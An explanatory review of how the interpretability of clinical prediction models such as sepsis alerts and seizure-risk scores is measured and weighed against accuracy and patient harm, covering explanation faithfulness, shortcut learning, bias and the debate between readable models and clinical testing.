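# Measuring the interpretability of clinical machine-learning models and weighing it against accuracy and the risk of harm

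## Clinical prediction models, explanations and harmful behaviour

A clinical prediction model uses data about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. Older models were mostly built with statistical regression, while many newer ones use machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the prediction rule from the records of past patients. Hospitals use these models to warn of deterioration on the wards and to find disease in X-rays and scans, and some now use language models to help with diagnosis. In late 2024, about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in their practice, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026).

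Many of these models are opaque, meaning that the people who act on their outputs cannot follow how the models produce them. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs, whether from the model's own structure or from explanations of it. Usage varies, however. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "interpretability" only for the clarity of a model's inner functioning, and "explainability" for methods that give physicians explanations they can understand. Researchers also disagree about how much interpretability a hospital should require and what it should give up to get it.

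### From the patient record to the alert

A hypothetical model warns of sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that a severe infection can cause. It is monitoring a 67-year-old woman who had bowel surgery two days ago. Every 15 minutes it takes her latest heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results from the electronic record and computes her risk of sepsis. At noon her computed risk is 3%. By 4 p.m. she is breathing faster, her lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues run short of oxygen) has gone up, and the risk has reached 15%. The hospital's decision threshold, the risk at which staff should act, is 6%, so an alert appears on the nurse's screen. The nurse examines her and either calls a physician, who orders blood cultures, fluids and antibiotics, or decides that she is only in pain and dismisses the alert.

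A model's output is only a number until a clinician responds to it, and evidence from a real warning system suggests that the response matters a good deal. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals that found mortality 3.3 percentage points lower where clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomise the speed of response, so the prompt clinicians may also have differed in other ways.

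How good is the number itself? Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the hospital, 40 of them develop sepsis, and each patient counts once.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops sepsis | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Does not | 168 | 792 | 960 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. The 168 alerts for patients who never develop sepsis are false alarms. They outnumber the true alerts seven to one, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is only one in eight. Almost any model has a low positive predictive value when the condition is rare. Here, even a modest error rate among the 960 patients without sepsis produces far more false alarms than there are true alerts among the 40 who have it.

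Unlike sensitivity and false alarms, discrimination does not depend on where the hospital sets the threshold. Discrimination is the extent to which the model gives higher scores to patients who will have the condition than to patients who will not. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell the two groups apart and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. An AUROC of 0.80 means that if we randomly pick one patient who will develop sepsis and one who will not, the model has an 80% chance of giving the higher score to the patient who will.

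A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 15 of every 100 patients with a score of 15% develop sepsis. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUROC does not measure calibration, since dividing every probability by 100 leaves the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The surgical patient's 15% would become 0.15%, and the model would never trigger an alert.

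Calibration matters because choosing a risk threshold means judging how much unnecessary treatment is acceptable for each patient who needs it. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Choosing the more extensive operation at a risk of 10% or above means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a cancer warrants. Clinicians from different countries suggested that reasonable thresholds range from 5% to 40%. By the same arithmetic, a sepsis threshold of 6% means accepting about 16 false alarms per true one among patients whose predicted risk is exactly 6%. The overall ratio in the table is lower because most flagged patients have a higher predicted risk.

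The invented figures are not pessimistic. The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial product inside a widely used electronic record system. By the vendor's count, 731 hospitals were using its second version in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated that version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

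Even these figures depend on whether one counts patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the same product at three hospitals around Boston, without tuning it to local patients. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts per true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a given score, AUROC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 per true one. The hourly measure is closer to what a nurse who sees an alert wants to know. Because a clinical model's accuracy is rarely a single number, anyone weighing it against interpretability needs to say which measure they mean.

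### Readable models and explanations of opaque ones

One way to build a sepsis model is to make it interpretable, meaning that a person can read its structure. Quick SOFA, an existing bedside score, gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, so a nurse can add up the points and see why a patient scored two. Short decision trees and simple regression formulas are also interpretable.

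The current Epic model, by contrast, is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble with 66 inputs. It sums the outputs of many decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. A person could read every tree and still not understand how the model reaches its predictions. For such models, people use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output that a separate method produces after training.

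The line between interpretable and uninterpretable models is not sharp. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, place models on a continuum according to how much mental effort a user needs to understand them. A regression with three hundred terms is much harder to understand than one with three, although mathematically they are the same kind of object. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be checked. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language-processing networks. Researchers took these weights to show what the network was relying on, until later tests cast doubt on that reading. A readable form also helps only the people who can see the model. The first Epic sepsis model was a penalised logistic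 regression, which is essentially a weighted sum, but it was proprietary.

Post-hoc explanations come in several kinds, and the surgical patient can illustrate most of them.

- An attribution gives each input a score for its influence on one output: against an average risk of 4%, her lactate adds 6 points, her breathing rate 4 and her heart rate 2, while her normal temperature takes off 1, which makes 15%.
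- A heatmap is an attribution for an image, with colour marking the regions that most influenced the output.
- A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the result, for example that with a normal lactate and breathing rate her risk would have stayed under 6%.
- A prototype explanation points to a similar earlier case, such as a patient who developed sepsis after the same operation.
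- Written reasons are sentences, nowadays usually from a language model, that give grounds for the output in ordinary prose.

Brown and colleagues also tested rules, which list conditions sufficient to keep the prediction the same. For example, as long as lactate and breathing rate stay above certain values, changes elsewhere in the record are unlikely to move the patient out of the high-risk group.

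Attributions are the most widely used explanations in practice. In medical imaging, 37 of the studies (72.5%) in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* used them. They are easy to over-interpret because an attribution describes an association inside the model and does not establish what is making the patient ill. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* points out that heatmaps also show only where in the image the model was sensitive, not what it detected there. A bright patch over the left lung might mean that the model detected pneumonia or a chest tube.

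### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness, sometimes called fidelity, is how well it matches what the model used. Its plausibility is how well it matches what clinical experts consider relevant. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the argument over interpretability depends on distinguishing them.

An explanation can be correct but implausible, as a case from the COVID-19 pandemic shows. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, in the same way as several published systems. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the laterality markers, the small labels that radiographers place on an image to show left and right. This explanation was implausible because no radiologist would diagnose COVID-19 from a label. But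 swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the networks' outputs more than swapping random patches of the same size, which showed that the explanation was correct. The positive and negative images came from different sources with different styles of marker, and the networks had learned to use the style.

A faithful but implausible heatmap therefore correctly reveals a problem with the model. Someone who grades explanations by whether doctors find them sensible would mark this heatmap down and prefer a method that reassuringly highlighted the lungs. Jacovi and Goldberg think that the reverse, a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may be the worst case, because it gives the user a false belief about how the model works. Written explanations are especially prone to this problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language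 models favours explanations that sound right, and that there is no agreed measure of whether those explanations are faithful.

Clinicians' reactions to explanations do not show whether the explanations are faithful either. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 39 nurses and physicians looked at explanations for five high-risk patients and reported more trust in the model after every kind of explanation, most of all after attributions. This finding is useful for designing a display, but the participants had no way to tell whether the explanations were faithful, and convincing but unfaithful ones would presumably have raised their trust too.

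Stability and usefulness also matter in a clinic. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a slight rotation of the image. It is useful to the extent that it improves a person's performance on a defined task. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose checking all four properties and insist on keeping plausibility and faithfulness separate.

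### How a model can harm patients

Harmful model behaviour means outputs that can injure patients because of a systematic fault. An example is a model that misses the same type of patient every time, for a reason someone could have found. A model with 60% sensitivity will also miss some patients by chance, but those misses are not harmful behaviour in this sense.

The X-ray markers are a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid clinical link to the condition. Shortcuts make a model look better than it is until the pattern disappears, and DeGrave and colleagues' networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Sepsis models have a related problem. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, which Wong and colleagues list among the likely reasons for its poor performance. Physicians who order antibiotics often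 already suspect infection, so a warning based on the order comes too late to help much.

Bias against a group is a second source of harm, and it can be hard to identify. At the hospitals Tuttle and colleagues studied, the updated sepsis model caught 67% of cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The younger group had only 54 cases, so the estimate is rough, but the gap is large. Yet the model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it in the younger group than in the older one (AUROC 0.87 against 0.75). Sepsis is rare in the young and their scores run low, so a single threshold for all ages leaves most of their cases below it. Some of the harm therefore comes from how a hospital uses the score, which no explanation of the model's inner workings would reveal.

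A hospital may also start treating sicker patients or buy a laboratory analyser that reports slightly different values, and a model that fitted the old data then fits the new data less well. Differences between sites have the same effect. In Wong and colleagues' study, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, after each had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or receive far too many alerts.

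A model can also be trained on the wrong target, a label that differs from what clinicians care about. If the label for sepsis is a billing code, the model learns to predict which patients the hospital bills for sepsis. Clinical definitions are better but can have the same problem. The one that Wong and colleagues used requires an order for cultures and antibiotics, so it labels patients as free of sepsis if nobody recognised or treated it, even though these are the patients a warning system most needs to find.

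Treatment can distort what a model learns, as when a pneumonia model came to rate asthma as protective. It can also make a harmful model look accurate. If clinicians withhold treatment because a model predicts a bad outcome, the lack of treatment can cause that outcome and make the prediction look correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that models with good discrimination or calibration after deployment can still harm patients through such self-fulfilling prophecies. They want evaluators to examine treatment decisions and patient outcomes.

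Medical device engineers compare dangers like these using a fixed set of terms, on which the international standard ISO 14971 bases a process. A hazard is a potential source of harm to a patient, such as a low score for someone who is developing sepsis. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The invented model misses 16 patients in every 1,000. Suppose that for one in eight of them, the low score reassures staff and treatment comes too late to prevent death or lasting organ damage. The risk is then two such harms per 1,000 admissions. A risk control is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. If nurses check every patient at fixed times, whatever the score, and catch half of those cases, the residual risk is one per 1,000.

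An explanation can also control risk, but only if it changes what somebody does. For example, an engineer might see the markers highlighted and retrain the network, or a nurse might notice that a score rests on a faulty reading. Explanations can also increase risk, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong score may well encourage over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

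### Three positions

Some researchers, notably the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argue that for decisions this serious, hospitals should use models whose structure people can read. Others would judge a model only by its accuracy and its tested effect on patients. A third group accepts opaque models but wants explanations of them as part of the evidence that they are safe. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use.

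This disagreement is partly about values, but evidence can address much of it. If readable models are much less accurate than opaque ones, insisting on them means missing patients whom an opaque model would have identified, so the size of any difference in accuracy matters. Explanations can serve as safety evidence only if someone can measure their quality and compare it across models, and if they reveal shortcuts, biases and other harmful behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

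## The case for models that can be read directly

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from Rudin (2018). In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about that model. If the explanation matched the model for every possible patient, the two would be equivalent, and the hospital could use the explanation instead. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the clinician reads the calculation itself.

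Suppose that explanations of the invented sepsis model are correct nine times out of ten. The model produces 192 alerts per 1,000 patients, so about 19 of those alerts come with a wrong explanation, and the nurse cannot tell which ones. Rudin concludes that one cannot trust such explanations, and therefore cannot trust the model. The second conclusion does not follow from the first, because a hospital could distrust every explanation and still have good evidence from clinical testing that the model works.

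Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that are themselves small models trained to copy a large one. A copy can agree with the original on almost every case while using different inputs. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a copy could reproduce most of the predictions from race and wrongly suggest that the original uses it. The argument is weaker against narrower explanations. The statement that a patient's lactate raised her score leaves a lot out, but it can still be true. Rudin replies that explanations often leave out the information the reader needs. She shows a photograph of a dog for which the heatmaps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

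A readable model also helps a clinician account for facts the model never received. If the surgical patient takes a drug that slows her heart, her heart rate understates how ill she is. A nurse who can see how many points the heart rate contributed can judge how far to adjust the score.

These arguments would not persuade a hospital if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin thinks they usually are not, at least for data with meaningful columns such as laboratory results. Her theoretical reason is that many different models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well. The larger this group, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This is a good reason to look for one, though it does not guarantee that such a model exists. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one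 performs equally well. Hospitals would not have to give up any accuracy under this rule. A milder version would only require vendors of opaque models to report how accurate an interpretable alternative was.

The philosophers Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard go further and defend choosing a readable model even when it is less accurate. They argue that people often reject an algorithm's advice when they find it opaque, even if following it would produce better results. Suppose the opaque sepsis model flags 24 of the 40 patients who develop sepsis and staff act on half of those alerts, so 12 patients get early treatment. If a readable model flags only 20 of the 40 but staff act on 70% of the alerts, 14 patients get early treatment.

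Those percentages are made up, and the argument depends on the real ones. Some evidence points the other way. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites research in which people struggled to spot glitches even in quite simple interpretable models, because they had too much information to process.

### A points score worked by hand

Points scores are among the simplest readable models, and doctors have written hundreds of them. An algorithm can also build one from data. For example, the 2HELPS2B score estimates a critically ill patient's risk of having a seizure. It uses the patient's history and an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

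A hypothetical 58-year-old man is unresponsive after a brain haemorrhage and had a seizure in the ambulance. His EEG shows sharp discharges that repeat about once a second over the left side of the brain, as well as some isolated spikes.

| Item | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side | 1 | 1 |
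| Any repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 | 0 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of the pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 | 1 |
| History of seizures | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **3** |

*BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring* lists a 50% risk of seizure for a total score of 3. Struck (2020) recommends at least 24 hours of recording for anyone who scores 2 or more, while one hour is enough for a score of 0. If the man's family later explains that the event in the ambulance was only a faint, the physician subtracts a point and the risk falls to 27%.

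*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes the method behind the 2HELPS2B seizure-risk score. The algorithm searches for whole-number points that minimise the prediction error plus a fixed penalty for each item used, so an item stays only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty. This is hard to compute, and Rudin notes that the obvious shortcut, rounding the weights of an ordinary regression, tends to give less accurate scores. Medical Xpress' *2HELPS2B model identifies seizure risk in critically ill* (2017) reported that 2HELPS2B had an AUROC of 0.819 on 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients.

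Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, tested the score on 670 shorter recordings, mostly of 20 to 30 minutes, at a hospital in Taiwan. Seizures followed 12% of the recordings that scored 1 and all five that scored 4 or more. Because the score is readable, other hospitals can easily see what produced these results before they adopt it. A history of seizures was present in 44% of the recordings, and no other item in more than 12%, so in this unit the score mostly identified patients who had already had a seizure.

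A short score is also easy to reuse for predicting other outcomes. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) examines whether 2HELPS2B predicts failure to wake up and death in hospital, which were not used to set its points.

### From points to curves

Each point on the 2HELPS2B score adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A score of 3 corresponds to log odds of 0, or a 50% risk, so a score of 4 corresponds to 73% and a score of 5 to 88%. Log odds are convenient for adding up evidence because any total converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

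A generalised additive model does the same sum but replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here y is the outcome, coded 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts that probability to log odds, and b is a baseline. Each xᵢ is one input, such as age, and fᵢ is a curve showing how much each value of that input adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Some versions add terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other. A reader can view each of these terms as a coloured grid.

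In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a model of this kind to predict death from pneumonia. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. For a patient with both who is otherwise average, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk. These contributions look like the attributions computed for opaque models, but they don't have to be estimated because they are the terms the model adds up.

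The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, is a modern way to fit the curves. Like the current Epic sepsis model, it is a boosted ensemble of decision trees, but each tree may use only one input or one pair of inputs. All the trees that use only age add up to a single curve for age that a person can inspect. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) shows such a curve for a measure of blood oxygenation in intensive care, with high risk at low values and low risk at the top of the range. The trees can also follow sudden steps in the data that smoother curves miss, which helps accuracy but adds bumps to the curves that need explaining.

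### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

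They did so because a less accurate model, made of readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals usually admitted such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other patients. But the new model was supposed to decide who needed to be in hospital. If it treated asthma as protective, it could send these patients home without the care that had been keeping them alive.

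The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without the asthma variable, but they worried about faults they had not found. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had picked up the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it to zero or to a positive number.

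Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets about twenty years later. It had 46 variables for each of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their fullest additive model had 56 terms, made up of one curve for each variable and 10 pairwise terms that the algorithm selected from 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. An editor can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Since every term averages zero across the training patients, deleting one does not push predictions up or down overall.

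The graphs also showed two patterns that researchers on the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that this is again because these patients received earlier and more aggressive care.

They compared the accuracy of several models on this task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

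| Model | AUROC, pneumonia death | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The neural networks of the 1990s are missing from this table. They scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model. So in this case, choosing the readable model meant losing little or no accuracy.

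However, AUROC could not have revealed the asthma problem. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model scores better on the test if it rates asthma as protective. The study is therefore strong evidence that reading a model can uncover a danger that cannot be seen in accuracy figures. It is weaker evidence that the deployed model must be readable, because a hospital could use a readable model to find problems in its data, then repair and deploy an opaque one. The original researchers rejected this approach because a more flexible model might have learned dangerous patterns that the readable one had not.

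### What a reader can miss

Doctors noticed the asthma term because they know asthma is dangerous in someone with pneumonia. A faulty pattern that looks reasonable is much harder to catch. The same model gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nobody had measured, presumably because doctors skip the test in people who look well. Few readers would object to that pattern, but the model would underestimate the risk in a hospital that simply orders fewer tests.

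Readers may also mistake associations for causes. The pneumonia model's curve for age jumps at about 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might be an artefact or might occur because doctors treat the very old differently. They warn that the graphs describe the model accurately but are still based on correlation. Opaque models have the same limitation, but it is easier to forget when the graph is clear.

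Correlated variables make this worse because the model can divide one effect among several of them. If the researchers had deleted the asthma variable and retrained the model, it might have attributed part of asthma's apparent benefit to wheezing or chronic lung disease. Editing the asthma curve after training avoids this, but it doesn't remove any part of the treatment effect already included in the other curves.

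Editing a model also carries risks. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool that lets physicians redraw the curves, and used it on the same pneumonia model. They removed the asthma effect. They also found that predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. They raised it to match the risk for slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. The edit is cautious, but nobody knows whether it is correct. The drop might come from having data on very few patients that old, or people who live to 100 might be unusually resilient. A data scientist who tried the tool worried that anyone could "just add whatever relationship they want".

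Still, the physician on the team had a good reason to edit a second model, which predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis. Its temperature curve had small unexplained dips at high fevers. The physician flattened them because the model might miss a child whose temperature fell in a dip, and the child might die. An opaque model could contain similar dips without anyone knowing.

Size is a harder problem, since the readmission model used 3,956 variables and had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for each patient and showed the largest. They estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one person. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top four were all counts of earlier hospital stays. Sorting works for explaining a single prediction. A list of the top six terms is incomplete, which is one of Rudin's complaints about post-hoc methods, but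 each number on it is exact. Sorting does not help much with checking the whole model, because nobody is going to inspect thousands of graphs for another error like the one with asthma.

Rudin would use fewer variables. She cites the finding that people can handle only about seven items at once. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) presents a score for the risk of death in intensive care that uses 15 variables and reportedly performs as well as opaque models. Each variable has several cut-offs and totals can exceed 100 points, so a nurse would probably want a computer to add up the score. A committee could still check every line in an afternoon.

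### Images and other complex data

Simple models are hardest to use on scans and photographs, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Grote distinguishes strong interpretability, which means using a simple model such as a regression or a decision tree, from moderate interpretability, which means combining a deep neural network with readable parts. He doubts that simple models can match the best networks on images. Rudin agrees that sparse models make little sense for pixels and proposes networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, called prototypes. These networks add up the similarities to reach an answer, so the comparisons they display are part of the computation.

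Grote examines a model of this kind that predicts whether a breast lesion on a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and training penalised the network for relying on irrelevant areas. Its AUROC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that it is unclear how well an unconstrained network would have performed, and that nobody has yet shown that the design reduces diagnostic errors.

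He also questions the distinction between built-in and post-hoc explanations, asking whether an attention map that engineers build into a network's last layers is more faithful than one they add afterward. The prototype design partly addresses this concern, because the prediction depends on the displayed similarities. But deep layers still compute those similarities, so a radiologist can see that the network matched this lesion's edge to an earlier lesion's without learning which features made them alike.

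Despite these doubts, Grote conditionally sides with Rudin. He would rather have a model whose behaviour people understand reasonably well and that works consistently across hospitals than one that performs brilliantly in some settings and fails badly in others. His case for interpretable models depends on their being more consistent, which he presents as a promise that still needs testing.

Recent work has broadened the idea of an interpretable model. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, accept that simple scores may be too inaccurate for complex data such as gene activity. One of their alternatives groups genes by biological pathway and learns a weight for each group. In an earlier study, a model of this type predicted tumour volume at least as accurately as random forests while using far fewer variables.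 A researcher can see which pathways matter, but a physician can see much more in a points score. Their alternatives also include models that first pass the data through a neural network, and it is doubtful whether anyone can read those directly.

Others use opaque systems to produce readable ones. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) uses a language model to write clinical decision rules that people can inspect. The language model remains opaque, but decisions about patients depend only on the written rules. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) converts opaque heart-transplant models into nomograms, charts on which a clinician reads off points for each variable and adds them up. This follows Rudin's first argument, that if a simple copy of a model is good enough, the copy should be used instead. The copy then has to predict well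 on its own, whether or not it is faithful to the original, so the study tested the nomograms on patients from a later period.

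## The case for accuracy and clinical testing over interpretability

Hospitals can test a model on new patients even if nobody understands how it works. Some researchers think hospitals should choose models based on the results of such tests and give interpretability little weight by comparison. Grote credits the philosopher Alex John London with first making this case for clinical machine learning, in 2019. London compares opaque models to drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

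### The comparison with drugs

London's argument has four steps:

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy, so doctors often rely on treatments without knowing how they work.
2. Where knowledge is patchy, careful trials are a better guide than theories about why a treatment ought to work.
3. An opaque model is in the same position as such a treatment, because people can establish that it works without knowing how.
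4. Hospitals should therefore judge a model by its tested performance at a stated task. Choosing a less accurate model because people can read it will harm patients, unless some other benefit makes up for the loss.

The claims about medicine are well supported. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible theories have also hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene got more lung cancer and died more often than those who did not. London adds that a physician's own judgement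 is often opaque. Two equally qualified doctors may disagree about how a patient's other illnesses should change her treatment, and neither may be able to say exactly how they decided.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". The harm from choosing a less accurate model is easy to work out for the invented sepsis models. The opaque model flags 24 of 40 cases and the readable one flags 20, so the readable model leaves four more patients per 1,000 without a warning. If staff respond equally well to both models and, as before, one in eight missed patients comes to serious harm, choosing the readable model causes one extra death or case of lasting organ damage per 2,000 admissions.

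Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard would object that staff do not respond equally well to both models. But a trial that counted deaths and organ damage would include the effect of how staff respond, so if the objection is right, patients in the trial should do better with the readable model. London could accept that result.

He requires much more than a good AUROC. He wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks it has been tested for, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test the model on data from varied settings and look for circumstances in which it fails. Trials should then compare it with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients, and checks should continue after a hospital starts using it.

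London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. He points out that the model was right about who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different task, deciding who could go home. He concludes that developers must match the data and the tests to the decision. That seems correct, but the researchers discovered the mismatch by reading a model, and accuracy on past records could not have revealed it. A trial might have, but only after clinicians had used the model to send people with asthma home and some had become gravely ill.

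### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use the theory of knowledge to reach a similar conclusion. Their view, which they call computational reliabilism, is that a physician is justified in believing a system's output if the system produces trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from comparing outputs with known answers, from checking that results are not artefacts of the model's assumptions, from the record of past successes and failures, and from expert judgement. On this view, an oncologist could trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by an opaque program. Physicians already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain.

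Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only shift the problem of trust from the algorithm to the explanation. If a second algorithm produces a heatmap to explain the first, the physician needs a reason to believe that the heatmap shows what the first algorithm did, and the second algorithm may be just as hard to follow. This is a good objection to trusting a post-hoc explanation without testing it, but it has little force against a points score such as 2HELPS2B, which involves no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma mostly question readable models by asking whether building them would defeat the purpose of using AI, which depends on how much accuracy is lost.

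Their position on transparency also shifts. They say that reliabilism does not require it, but later describe it as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. Grote objects instead that the theory is too vague to apply. It sets no minimum accuracy, and because it defines a reliable system by comparison with an unreliable one, a model that is slightly better than a very poor predecessor could count as reliable.

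Even when an algorithm's output is reliable, a physician still has to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One physician gives antibiotics immediately, to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both accept the prediction, and more information about how the algorithm reached it might not settle their disagreement.

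### Where models differ from drugs

Grote thinks the main weakness in London's comparison is that a lithium tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, while a model's performance depends on the local patients, equipment and record-keeping. He notes that a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. In one case, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade.

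Drugs also work differently in different people, and Grote acknowledges that philosophers dispute how far trial results carry over to ordinary practice. But a new laboratory analyser can change how well a model performs at a hospital, while a drug's chemistry stays the same.

Vendors also replace their software. Epic kept the same name for its sepsis model when it replaced the first version, a regression, with an ensemble of decision trees, but a trial of one would have provided little evidence about the other.

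None of this undermines London's preference for testing, since he already asks for varied test data and continued checks, but it does mean that meeting his standard takes many patients and a lot of time. If the sepsis model's true sensitivity is 60%, a hospital needs about 92 patients with sepsis to measure it to within 10 percentage points either way with 95% confidence. At 4 cases per 100 patients, the hospital would have to follow about 2,300 people, and start again after a major update to the model. Checking a small group, such as the patients under 34 at the Boston hospitals, takes much longer.

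Readable models can fail in a new hospital too. Grote says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new settings. But before staff have collected thousands of local cases, they can look for an obviously unsuitable input more easily in a transparent model than in an opaque one.

### False reassurance about single patients

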